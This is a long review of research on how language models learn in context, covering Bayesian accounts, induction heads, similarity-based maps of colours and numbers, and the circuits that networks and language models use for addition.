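Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the fact that documents tend to be coherent. A short online biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that can identify a biography from its opening words will predict the rest of it better, so next-token prediction rewards this ability. Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for whatever stays constant through a document in this way. They argue that a model can infer the concept shared by the examples in a prompt just as it infers the concept behind a document:

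P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model acquired in pretraining. Each concept makes its own prediction, and its posterior probability determines how much that prediction counts. As examples accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the concept that fits them all. On this account, the prompt does not teach the model anyone's nationality. The model already had that information, and the examples only establish that it is relevant.

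However, prompts contain jumps that would not appear in a normal biography, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that inference can still work despite these jumps in an idealised case. They assumed that the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (random processes in which an unseen state produces each word and then changes) and that the network has learned their distribution perfectly. With enough examples, the network's top prediction becomes the best possible one, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away. Longer examples help because they contain more normal text for each join.

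They also trained small networks on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training documents contained only one concept, when their words followed one another at random, and when the prompts used concepts that were absent from training. The theory predicts the last failure, since Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. But it doesn't explain how a network could learn a task from the prompt that was absent from its training.

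### Memorising and generalising

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, approached this question through rational analysis. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew the environment exactly and could work out the best responses to it. There were three kinds of task:

- **Urns.** Each sequence is a series of balls drawn from an urn with a fixed mix of colours, with each ball returned before the next draw. The network predicts the next colour.
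- **Linear regression.** Each sequence lists inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, plus some noise. The network predicts the output for a new input.
- **Classification.** Each sequence pairs noisy items with labels. The network supplies the label for another noisy version of one of the items.

Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of urns, rules or labelled items from a broad distribution, and built every training sequence from these. They call the number of them the task diversity, D. A network could respond in either of two ideal ways. The memorising predictor assumes that the current sequence comes from one of the D training tasks:

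M(next | context) = Σ P(next | w, context) × P(w | context), summed over the training tasks w.

The generalising predictor allows for any task in the broad distribution:

G(next | context) = ∫ P(next | w, context) × p(w | context) dw, over all possible tasks w.

The memorising and generalising predictors both use Bayes' rule and differ only in their priors. Suppose, for example, that training used two urns equally often, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. After two red balls, the likelihoods of the urns are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the posterior probability of the redder urn is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941. The memorising predictor gives the next ball a probability of 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765 of being red. If the generalising predictor starts with a uniform prior, where every proportion of red is equally likely, its prediction is (reds + 1)/(draws + 2), which here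 is 3/4.

| Draws so far, all red | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.917 |

Over the first three draws, the predictions differ by at most 0.015, well within the error of a trained network. After ten draws, they differ widely. The memorising predictor cannot go above 0.80 because no urn in its prior has a higher proportion of red.

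Wurgaft and colleagues compared the transformers' predictions with both ideal predictors throughout training. With few training tasks, the networks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and with many they stayed close to the generalising one. With an intermediate number, a network first generalised and then shifted towards memorising as training continued. The early generalisation seems odd at first, because the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training data, so one might expect training to favour it from the start.

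Their explanation is that training trades loss against complexity. They treat it as a second Bayesian inference, this time over the two predictors. The prior favours the simpler one and the training data favour the one with the lower loss. After N training steps, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK,

where ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. In full, ΔK = log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs that implement each predictor. Nobody can compute such lengths exactly, so the researchers ran several file compressors on the code and data for each predictor and took the smallest result. The exponent 1 − α reflects the fact that networks gain less and less from additional data. The network's predicted output is then an average of M and G, in which M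 has the weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

Early in training N is small, the complexity penalty dominates, and the network generalises. As N grows, the evidence catches up and the network moves towards memorising. More training tasks mean more to store, so ΔK rises, and the memorising predictor's advantage also shrinks because a large enough sample of urns resembles the whole distribution. The switch should come when η = 0, at

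N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL would make the switch come four times later. In the urn experiments, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, although the last two measured switches departed from the predicted curve. The formula also implies that if ΔL falls close enough to zero, a network could keep generalising however long it trains.

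The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' outputs under some training conditions, without looking at the weights, and then predicted the outputs under others. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression predictions and agreed with 92% of the classifications. For urns, the rank correlation was 0.97.

This fit is much closer than the cipher studies achieved, but the setting is far simpler. The researchers chose tasks where two predictors account for nearly everything a network does, and they tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks. They also fitted the value of β, which nobody has derived from the training objective. That value fell as they made the networks wider, so the complexity penalty depends on the architecture as well as on the problem.

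### Recovering beliefs from continuations

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, criticise identifying a network's strategy by comparing predictions. (A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences like these, each generated by a hidden task.) The prediction for the next ball depends only on the average of the posterior, and very different posteriors can have the same average. Before any draws, both predictors in the urn example give red a probability of 0.5, although the memorising predictor's prior allows only 0.2 or 0.8 as the proportion of red and the generalising predictor's allows anything from 0 to 1. After two reds, their predictions are 0.765 and 0.750, but the memorising posterior gives zero probability to urns that are more than 90% red, while the generalising posterior gives them 27%.

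Their remedy is predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from Bayesian statistics. The researcher gives the network a prompt, draws the next ball from the network's predicted probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until the sequence is long. The proportion of red in the finished sequence is one sample of the hidden proportion. Samples from many such sequences approximate the network's implied posterior, or its implied prior if the prompt was empty. With the two training urns and no prompt, a perfect memoriser would produce sequences close to 20% or 80% red, while a perfect generaliser would produce every proportion equally often.

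This works because a long continuation contains many predictions, each made after a different history. The effect of an initial run of reds on later draws depends on the whole posterior, including its spread.

Aswadi and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer trained on sequences of zeros and ones, with every proportion of ones equally likely. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the sampled posterior closely followed the exact posterior. They then trained networks on urns with twelve colours, on linear regression and on Markov chains, where each token depends on the one before it. With prompts of 16 draws from the urns, the recovered posteriors revealed a shift from memorising to generalising as the number of training urns grew, which comparing predictions did not reveal at this prompt length.

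In all three families, they found both the shift with task diversity and the temporary generalisation that Wurgaft and colleagues had studied. Wurgaft and colleagues' main urn experiments used sequences of 128 or 256 draws, which allow the two predictors to differ more. The criticism therefore undermines the measurement method more than the conclusion.

Predictive Monte Carlo assumes that the network's continuations behave like draws from one fixed task, but researchers have no practical way to verify this for a trained transformer. When Aswadi and colleagues gave a regression network a prompt from outside its training tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither ideal. They could not tell whether the network differed from both ideals or the assumption had failed. They also do not know whether the method would work on large language models.

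### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the mechanism inside the network. They studied a circuit made of two attention heads in different layers, which completes a repeated pattern. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely when A appears again. One of their test passages was the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. When the model reaches another "Mrs", the circuit works as follows:

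1. A head in an earlier layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of "D", the first token of "Dursley", therefore carries a record that "Mrs" came before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records and attends to the position where they match.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability of "D" as the next token.

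The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so the circuit is not a stored table of common phrases. The circuit can also make predictions worse. When the passage first mentions "Mrs Potter", the model gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before it developed induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure is broader than success on tasks like the nationality prompt because it includes any benefit from having read more of the text. In their larger models, the gap was below 0.15 nats (a unit of information) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it reached about 0.4, which means the correct token was typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models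 never developed them and improved very little, as one would expect if the circuit needs two layers. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could match on the preceding token, one-layer models improved too.

The most direct evidence comes from ablation, or running the model with a component removed. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had the usual processing layers between the attention layers, ablation clearly showed that the heads contributed to in-context learning, but gave weaker evidence that they were responsible for most of it. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied mainly on timing. They acknowledge that learning to combine layers might have produced induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

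Later work extended the ablations to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so general damage does not explain the result. The 3-billion-parameter model's remaining ability suggests that something other than induction heads can do part of the job, and the leading models are far larger.

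*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) also gives a Bayesian theory of how the circuit forms, based on a simplified network that learns the copying step performed by the earlier head. A prior over attention patterns is weighed against the training data, and the copying pattern emerges suddenly once there is enough data. With linear attention, a simpler kind, it emerges gradually. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that induction heads appear later when training sequences are longer. These are theories of training, and a network could develop induction heads in this way without applying anything like Bayes' rule to its prompts.

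### How much the circuit explains

In its simplest form, an induction head counts which words have followed the current word earlier in the prompt. If "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" every time so far, counting alone gives "Dursley" a probability of 1 and "Potter" a probability of 0. Older language models, which predicted words from counts of short sequences called n-grams, also gave unobserved sequences a probability of 0. Their designers dealt with this problem by smoothing, which moves some probability from observed sequences to unobserved ones.

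D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can smooth its counts as well. In the case where only the current token matters for the next one, their formula for the probability of a next token m becomes

P(m) = (c/V + w × match(m) + other(m)) / (c + w × match + other).

Here V is the size of the vocabulary, match(m) is how often m has followed the current token, and other(m) is how often m has followed any other token. Match and other, written without (m), are the totals over all tokens. The strength of the attention weights sets w. If w is very large, only exact matches count. Suppose the current token has appeared once before, followed by B, and B also followed two of the ten other earlier tokens. With c = 0, the probability of B is 0.99 if w = 1,000 but 0.6 if w = 10, because a smaller w gives more weight to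 how common B is overall.

The number c comes from attention to a special token that marks the start of the text. It acts as a pseudo-count, as though the model had seen every possible token a few times before. The pseudo-count connects the circuit to Bayes' rule. When a separate uniform prior covers the tokens that can follow each token, the optimal prediction is (match(m) + 1)/(match + V), which is counting with a pseudo-count of one for each token. For an urn with two colours, every earlier ball counts as a match, and the rule becomes (reds + 1)/(draws + 2), the generalising predictor from the earlier example. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on sequences of this general kind. The transformers with a start token matched the optimal predictor, while those without one relied on partial matches.

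For some simple problems, then, researchers can derive the same formula from a prior or from the attention weights. But a counting rule cannot reproduce the memorising predictor, which stays at 0.80 after ten reds, because with any fixed pseudo-count the rule approaches 1 as the reds continue. A network that behaves like the memorising predictor must store the 80% and the 20% somewhere in its weights, and this circuit does not store them. The circuit also cannot explain why training produces a memoriser in one case and a generaliser in another, which Wurgaft and colleagues' formula is meant to explain.

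The nationality prompt also requires more than literal copying, which would produce "German" or "Indian" after "Marie Curie was". Olsson and colleagues suggest that in large models the same kind of circuit also matches tokens that are merely similar, and they observed some induction heads taking part in more abstract tasks. That might help explain why the model predicts a nationality, but the fact that Curie was Polish has to come from elsewhere in the network.

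An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that the Bayesian description doesn't depend on induction heads. They trained LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, on the same artificial documents as their transformers. With the smallest vocabulary and the longest prompts, the LSTM was right 96% of the time and the best transformer 85%. The LSTM must have done the inference with something other than an induction head. This is normal for an account at Marr's computational level, which is meant to hold across different mechanisms, but it also means finding induction heads in a model is weak evidence that the model is Bayesian.

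### Tests on full-scale language models

Nobody can write down the ideal predictor for a large language model, because nobody can list all the tasks in its training text. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, instead tested for a property that a Bayesian predictor should have whenever the order of the observations is irrelevant. It is called the martingale property. Given the first n observations, the prediction for the next one should be the same as for any later one:

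P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k.

After two reds, for example, the generalising predictor gives the third ball a probability of 0.75 of being red. Suppose the predictor generates the third ball and then predicts the fourth. The probability that the fourth is red is 0.80 if the generated ball is red and 0.60 if it is not. The average is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.75, the same as the original prediction. A generated ball contains no information about the urn, so it should not change the prediction on average. When it does, Falck and colleagues call the change an introspective hallucination.

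They illustrate the danger with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a company used a language model without this property to fill in the missing results, the conclusion could depend on which patient the model filled in first.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, the models saw 50 outcomes of a biased coin and continued the series. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, they drifted out of it more often. The larger GPT-3 did better on this task than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Falck and colleagues think may be an effect of post-training. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a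 test that described patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The long continuations are the weakest part of the evidence, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a model had a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it would do so within 25 steps 22% of the time and within 100 steps 63% of the time. They recognised this problem, so they gave more weight to short continuations and removed outliers.

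More basically, a Bayesian model may not have to pass the test, because the test assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Order matters a great deal in most text, and a Bayesian model whose prior came from ordinary documents might reasonably expect a series of coin flips to change partway through. Xie and colleagues' theory is about documents in which order matters, and the accuracy of their small transformer varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when they reordered the same four examples.

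The results therefore count against the view that these models reason like a statistician who knows that the draws are independent, but they don't refute Xie and colleagues' claim. However, if any effect of order can be explained as a belief about documents, calling a model Bayesian predicts very little until someone specifies the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise say that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. The drift is also a problem for using predictive Monte Carlo on a language model, because the spread of the sampled proportions would reflect drift as well as uncertainty.

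The models that Falck and colleagues tested are all old now. More recently, a group including Wurgaft and Lubana built a Bayesian formula for a language model's behaviour and tested it on new conditions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) combined examples in the prompt with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They found the vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

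They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, whether it would say various statements. The prompt already contained up to 128 answers that fitted a particular personality, and the researchers measured how likely the model was to continue in character. In their account, the examples are evidence for the personality and steering changes its prior. Both should simply add to the log odds:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

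where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples and b is the log prior odds without steering. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the model would need 16 examples before the personality became more likely than not. If steering added 2 to the log odds, 4 examples would be enough. If it subtracted 2, the model would need 36.

The researchers fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples needed to reach the crossover.

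Such accuracy helps predict when a long prompt will suddenly change a model's behaviour, but it is less clear that the equation reveals the model's beliefs. It has the same form as an ordinary logistic regression with two inputs, and a researcher could fit it without mentioning priors. It departs from ideal Bayesian updating, in which each independent example would add the same amount to the log odds and α would be zero. The equation also describes the model's average behaviour better than the model's individual answers.

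The experiments inside the model had mixed results. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, and very strong steering broke the pattern. Steering had no clear effect in another small model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues could not tell whether that model represents the personalities differently, does not represent them at all, or whether finding the vector requires a better method.

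## Numbers and addition: similarity judgements, algorithms and self-reports

Correct sums reveal little about how a language model adds, because different procedures can give the same answer. Addition is still one of the best-studied cases at the algorithmic level, because researchers know what intermediate steps each possible procedure would involve and can look for them. Some have asked models to judge how similar numbers are. Others have traced sums through the network and found several procedures.

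### From similarity ratings to a map

Suppose people rate how alike four colours are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a researcher subtracts each rating from 1 to get a dissimilarity. Suppose the dissimilarity is 0.5 for red and yellow, yellow and green, green and blue, and blue and red, but 0.7 for red and green and for yellow and blue. The colours cannot be placed on a line so that the distances between them match these dissimilarities. If red is at 0 and yellow is at 0.5, green must be at 0 or 1 to be 0.5 from yellow, and neither position is 0.7 from red. On a flat surface, the colours fit almost perfectly at the corners of a square with sides of 0.5, because its diagonals are about 0.71.

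Multidimensional scaling automates this search. A program gives each item a starting position and then moves the points around to reduce the total mismatch, for example

stress = Σ (distance between i and j on the map − dissimilarity of i and j)²,

summed over all pairs of items. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, and usually adds another only if it reduces the mismatch a lot. The program does not label the dimensions, so the researcher also has to interpret the shape.

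Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They described the stimuli in writing, giving each colour, for example, as a hex code such as #FF0000, whose three pairs of digits specify the amounts of red, green and blue. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples and asked the model to rate a new pair. The researchers averaged ten ratings of each pair from each model.

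The best correlations with human judgements were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. For pitch and consonants, the researchers could also compare two halves of the human raters, whose judgements correlated at 0.90 and 0.46. On these two, GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

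GPT-4's similarity ratings of 23 colours produced a colour wheel. GPT-3's similarity ratings of musical tones fell as the tones got further apart, but rose again at an octave (twelve semitones). Multidimensional scaling turned these ratings into the same kind of helix that human ratings produce, with one full turn per octave. The researchers had first averaged the ratings for all pairs separated by the same interval, which probably made the helix smoother, but the octave peak came from the ratings themselves.

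Unlike the two older models, GPT-4 was also trained on images, so it may not have learned the colour wheel from text alone. But its advantage over the older models was about the same for colour as for pitch, where images should not help. The older models' colour ratings also correlated with human ratings at above 0.6.

A model could judge the similarity of colours fairly well by doing arithmetic on their hex codes or by using textbook descriptions of colour. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, it mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. Arithmetic cannot explain all the colour results, because GPT-4 sorted the same hex codes differently in Russian, which has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, and its categories were broadly similar to those of Russian speakers. The maps are good evidence of how much can be learned about perception from text, which is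 what the researchers wanted to measure, but weaker evidence that the models use a wheel or a helix for anything besides answering questions about similarity.

### Tversky's objection

A scaling program will produce a map from almost any set of ratings, including ratings that do not behave like distances. Distances have to obey three rules:

- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

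Tversky objected that human judgements break these rules. In 1977 he reported that people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China was to North Korea, which violates symmetry. His example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of its location, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had very little in common.

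Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features instead:

similarity of a to b = θ × (shared features) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has).

If α is larger than β, the features that belong only to the first item count more. People who know few facts about North Korea and many about China will then rate the two as more similar when North Korea comes first. Tversky's weights can also change with the context, as they do when people compare Cuba first with an island and then with a communist state.

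Ku and colleagues think that this dispute matters for language models because networks represent information as vectors in a space. Critics have raised similar objections to the idea that a network can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors.

### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Digits can stand for a quantity or just for a string of characters, as in a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) used similarity ratings to study how language models handle this ambiguity. They asked six models released in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, which took a million prompts per model.

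They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. The measure for size was

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that it would also work for zero. For positive numbers, this is 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. The distance from 10 to 20 is therefore 0.5, while the distance from 910 to 920 is about 0.01. People's sense of number is similar, in that a fixed difference matters less as the numbers grow. The measure for spelling was Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. It is 1 for 100 and 200 but 3 for 199 and 200.

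The researchers then fitted the ratings with a weighted sum of the two measures. The table gives the average share of the variance that each measure explained. In two conditions, the prompt wrapped each number in int() or str(), which programmers use to mark integers and strings.

| Form of the number | Size and spelling together | Size alone | Spelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
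| int() | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| str() | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The separate shares add up to more than the combined one because numbers of similar size often have digits in common. Naming the type changed the balance between size and spelling, but both still had an influence. The influence of spelling is surprising because each number up to 999 is a single token in these models. The models never received the digits separately, so they must have learned from other text how each token is spelled.

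The mixture could produce a pattern like Tversky's example of Jamaica, Cuba and the Soviet Union. By spelling, 100 is close to 200, and by size, 200 is close to 199, but 100 and 199 are not especially close by either measure. However, this analysis could not have detected a violation of the third rule, because a weighted sum of two distances is also a distance. The researchers also averaged the two orders of each pair, which removed any asymmetry. The formula fits the averaged ratings fairly well, but that fit does not rule out Tversky's objection.

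For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers also trained probes to read the size and spelling distances from the activations. The size probe's output correlated at 0.92 with size distance and 0.39 with spelling distance. The spelling probe separated the two less well, correlating at 0.65 with spelling distance and 0.53 with size distance. These results suggest that the model contains both kinds of information, though probes need controls to be reliable.

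In the last experiment, the models had to choose the test tube with the concentration closest to a target. If the target is 785 parts per million and the available tubes contain 685 and 791, the right choice is 791, but 685 differs from the target by only one digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with the more similar digits 37% of the time, the 70B version 11% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

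The similarity ratings would not have predicted GPT-4o's success at comparing quantities. Spelling alone explained about 36% of the variance in its ratings and only 11% in those of Llama 3.1 70B, yet the Llama model made far more errors. The question "How similar?" is vague, so GPT-4o's ratings may have reflected how the numbers looked as well as their size, whereas the comparison task made clear that only size mattered.

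### Addition as rotation

Researchers first worked out the steps of an addition procedure in networks much smaller than a language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. They used a modulus of 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13.

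A network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but failed on most of the others, as though it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also became almost perfect on the other sums. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By then the network had placed the numbers on circles. In the simplest arrangement, each step of 1 is a turn of 360/113, or about 3.19°. This puts 55 at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. Adding the angles gives 401.4°, which is 41.4° past a full turn, the position of 13. The network does not need a separate step to find the remainder, because a full turn around the circle ends where it began.

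The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B.

For 55 and 71, this is (−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750, the cosine of 41.4°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for a step of 1. The right answer scores 1, but with steps of 3.19° the wrong answers 12 and 14 would each score 0.998, so a small error could change the result.

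The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely avoided this problem by using five circles. A step of 1 was 14 times as large on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large on the others. If the circles count equally, 13 gets a total score of 5. The five cosines for 14 are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, so its total is about −2.

To check this account, the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. Removing the other frequencies slightly improved it. A formula using only the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Other networks learn different frequencies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a simpler two-layer network's frequencies to its random starting weights.

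*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the late change in these networks as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The description fits because one compact procedure handles every sum, including the 70% that were not in the training data. But these networks had only one task to learn, so their success does not imply that a language model, which learns to add from ordinary text, would find the same procedure.

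### Two procedures with perfect scores

Even small networks trained only on modular addition do not always use the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with a modulus of 59, and in some they fixed the attention so that it could not vary with the input. These networks also placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but combined the numbers differently.

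A 12-hour clock, with 10 at 300° and 3 at 90°, illustrates the difference. The procedure that Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, adds the angles to get 390°, or 30°, which is 1. The Pizza procedure finds the point halfway between 10 and 3, which is inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is also 1. All pairs with the same total have their midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

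The Pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their totals are 8, 10 and 12. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One network got 33% of its sums right when the researchers left it with one circle, and 91% with three.

Confidence in the right answer also depends on how far apart the two numbers are in the Pizza procedure, but not in the Clock procedure. The Pizza procedure multiplies the right answer's score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is only 0.26 for 10 and 3 on the clock. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

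When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, the networks tended to switch from the Pizza to the Clock. This makes sense because the Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. But only about a third of the one-layer networks that solved the task had circular representations, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The researchers left most of the other procedures unexplained.

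An observer would therefore need a network's confidence scores or access to its activations to tell the Clock from the Pizza, even if they had its answers to every possible sum.

The number of algorithms also depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the different circuits all implement one abstract algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza, at least, both represent numbers as angles and combine several circles to produce an answer. They differ in how they combine two points on the same circle.

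### Helices and rules of thumb in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock procedure in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. When asked to add two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 81% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77% and Llama 3.1 8B 98%.

All three represented numbers in a form like the pitch helix. One direction tracked the size of the number, and four circles repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Adding angles on these circles can give the last digits of a sum such as 36 + 59. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step is 36°, so (ignoring full turns) 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, where all numbers ending in 5 are. On the circle that repeats every 100, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to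 342°, the position of 95.

To test whether the models relied on the helix, the researchers used activation patching between sums with different first numbers. They used the helix to reconstruct the activations for the first number in one sum, then inserted the reconstruction into a second sum. In GPT-J, this raised the score for the first sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the original activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as dividing by 5, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about a number.

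In GPT-J, addition seems to happen in the following order:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy information about the two helices to the last position in the prompt.
2. The processing layers between attention layers, from 14 to 18, build a helix for the total.
3. Later processing layers, from 19 to 27, use that helix to raise the probability of the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines two helices into one using trigonometric identities like the one in the small networks, but they could not isolate the calculation, so the paper's title overstates the evidence. They accept that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. The evidence for a helix representing the total was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

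The helix might help explain the test-tube errors of Llama 3.1 8B. All four periods are factors of 100, so 685 and 785 have the same position on every circle and differ only in the part that tracks size. But neither study tested this connection, and the main helix experiments used numbers below 100.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models had no single procedure for arithmetic. They patched individual neurons to find the ones that mattered most. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most sums right.

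Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Given 226 − 68, it added a little to the score of 158, and neurons that responded to other patterns added a little more, until 158 had the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their classification covered 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation.

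The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a total ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading the circle of period 10. They modelled GPT-J's most important neurons as combinations of waves with the helix's periods, and these approximations preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the neurons' real activity.

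The remaining disagreement is about how the neurons work together. GPT-J may calculate in stages, first building a representation of the total and then reading the answer from it, or each neuron may respond to the numbers on its own and add to the scores directly. The patching evidence for an intermediate helix favours stages, at least in GPT-J. But many neurons following simple rules could still turn the two helices into one, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain.

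### Claude's mental arithmetic and its own account

In 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features that people could interpret, and traced which of these contributed to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One produces a total of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and determines that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

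This method gets the right answer without an explicit carry, provided the rough total is off by less than 5. A rough total of 89 would lead to 85, the same answer a pupil would get by forgetting to carry, but 101 would lead to 105, which forgetting to carry cannot produce. If a model added this way, its wrong answers should sometimes be ten too high as well as ten too low.

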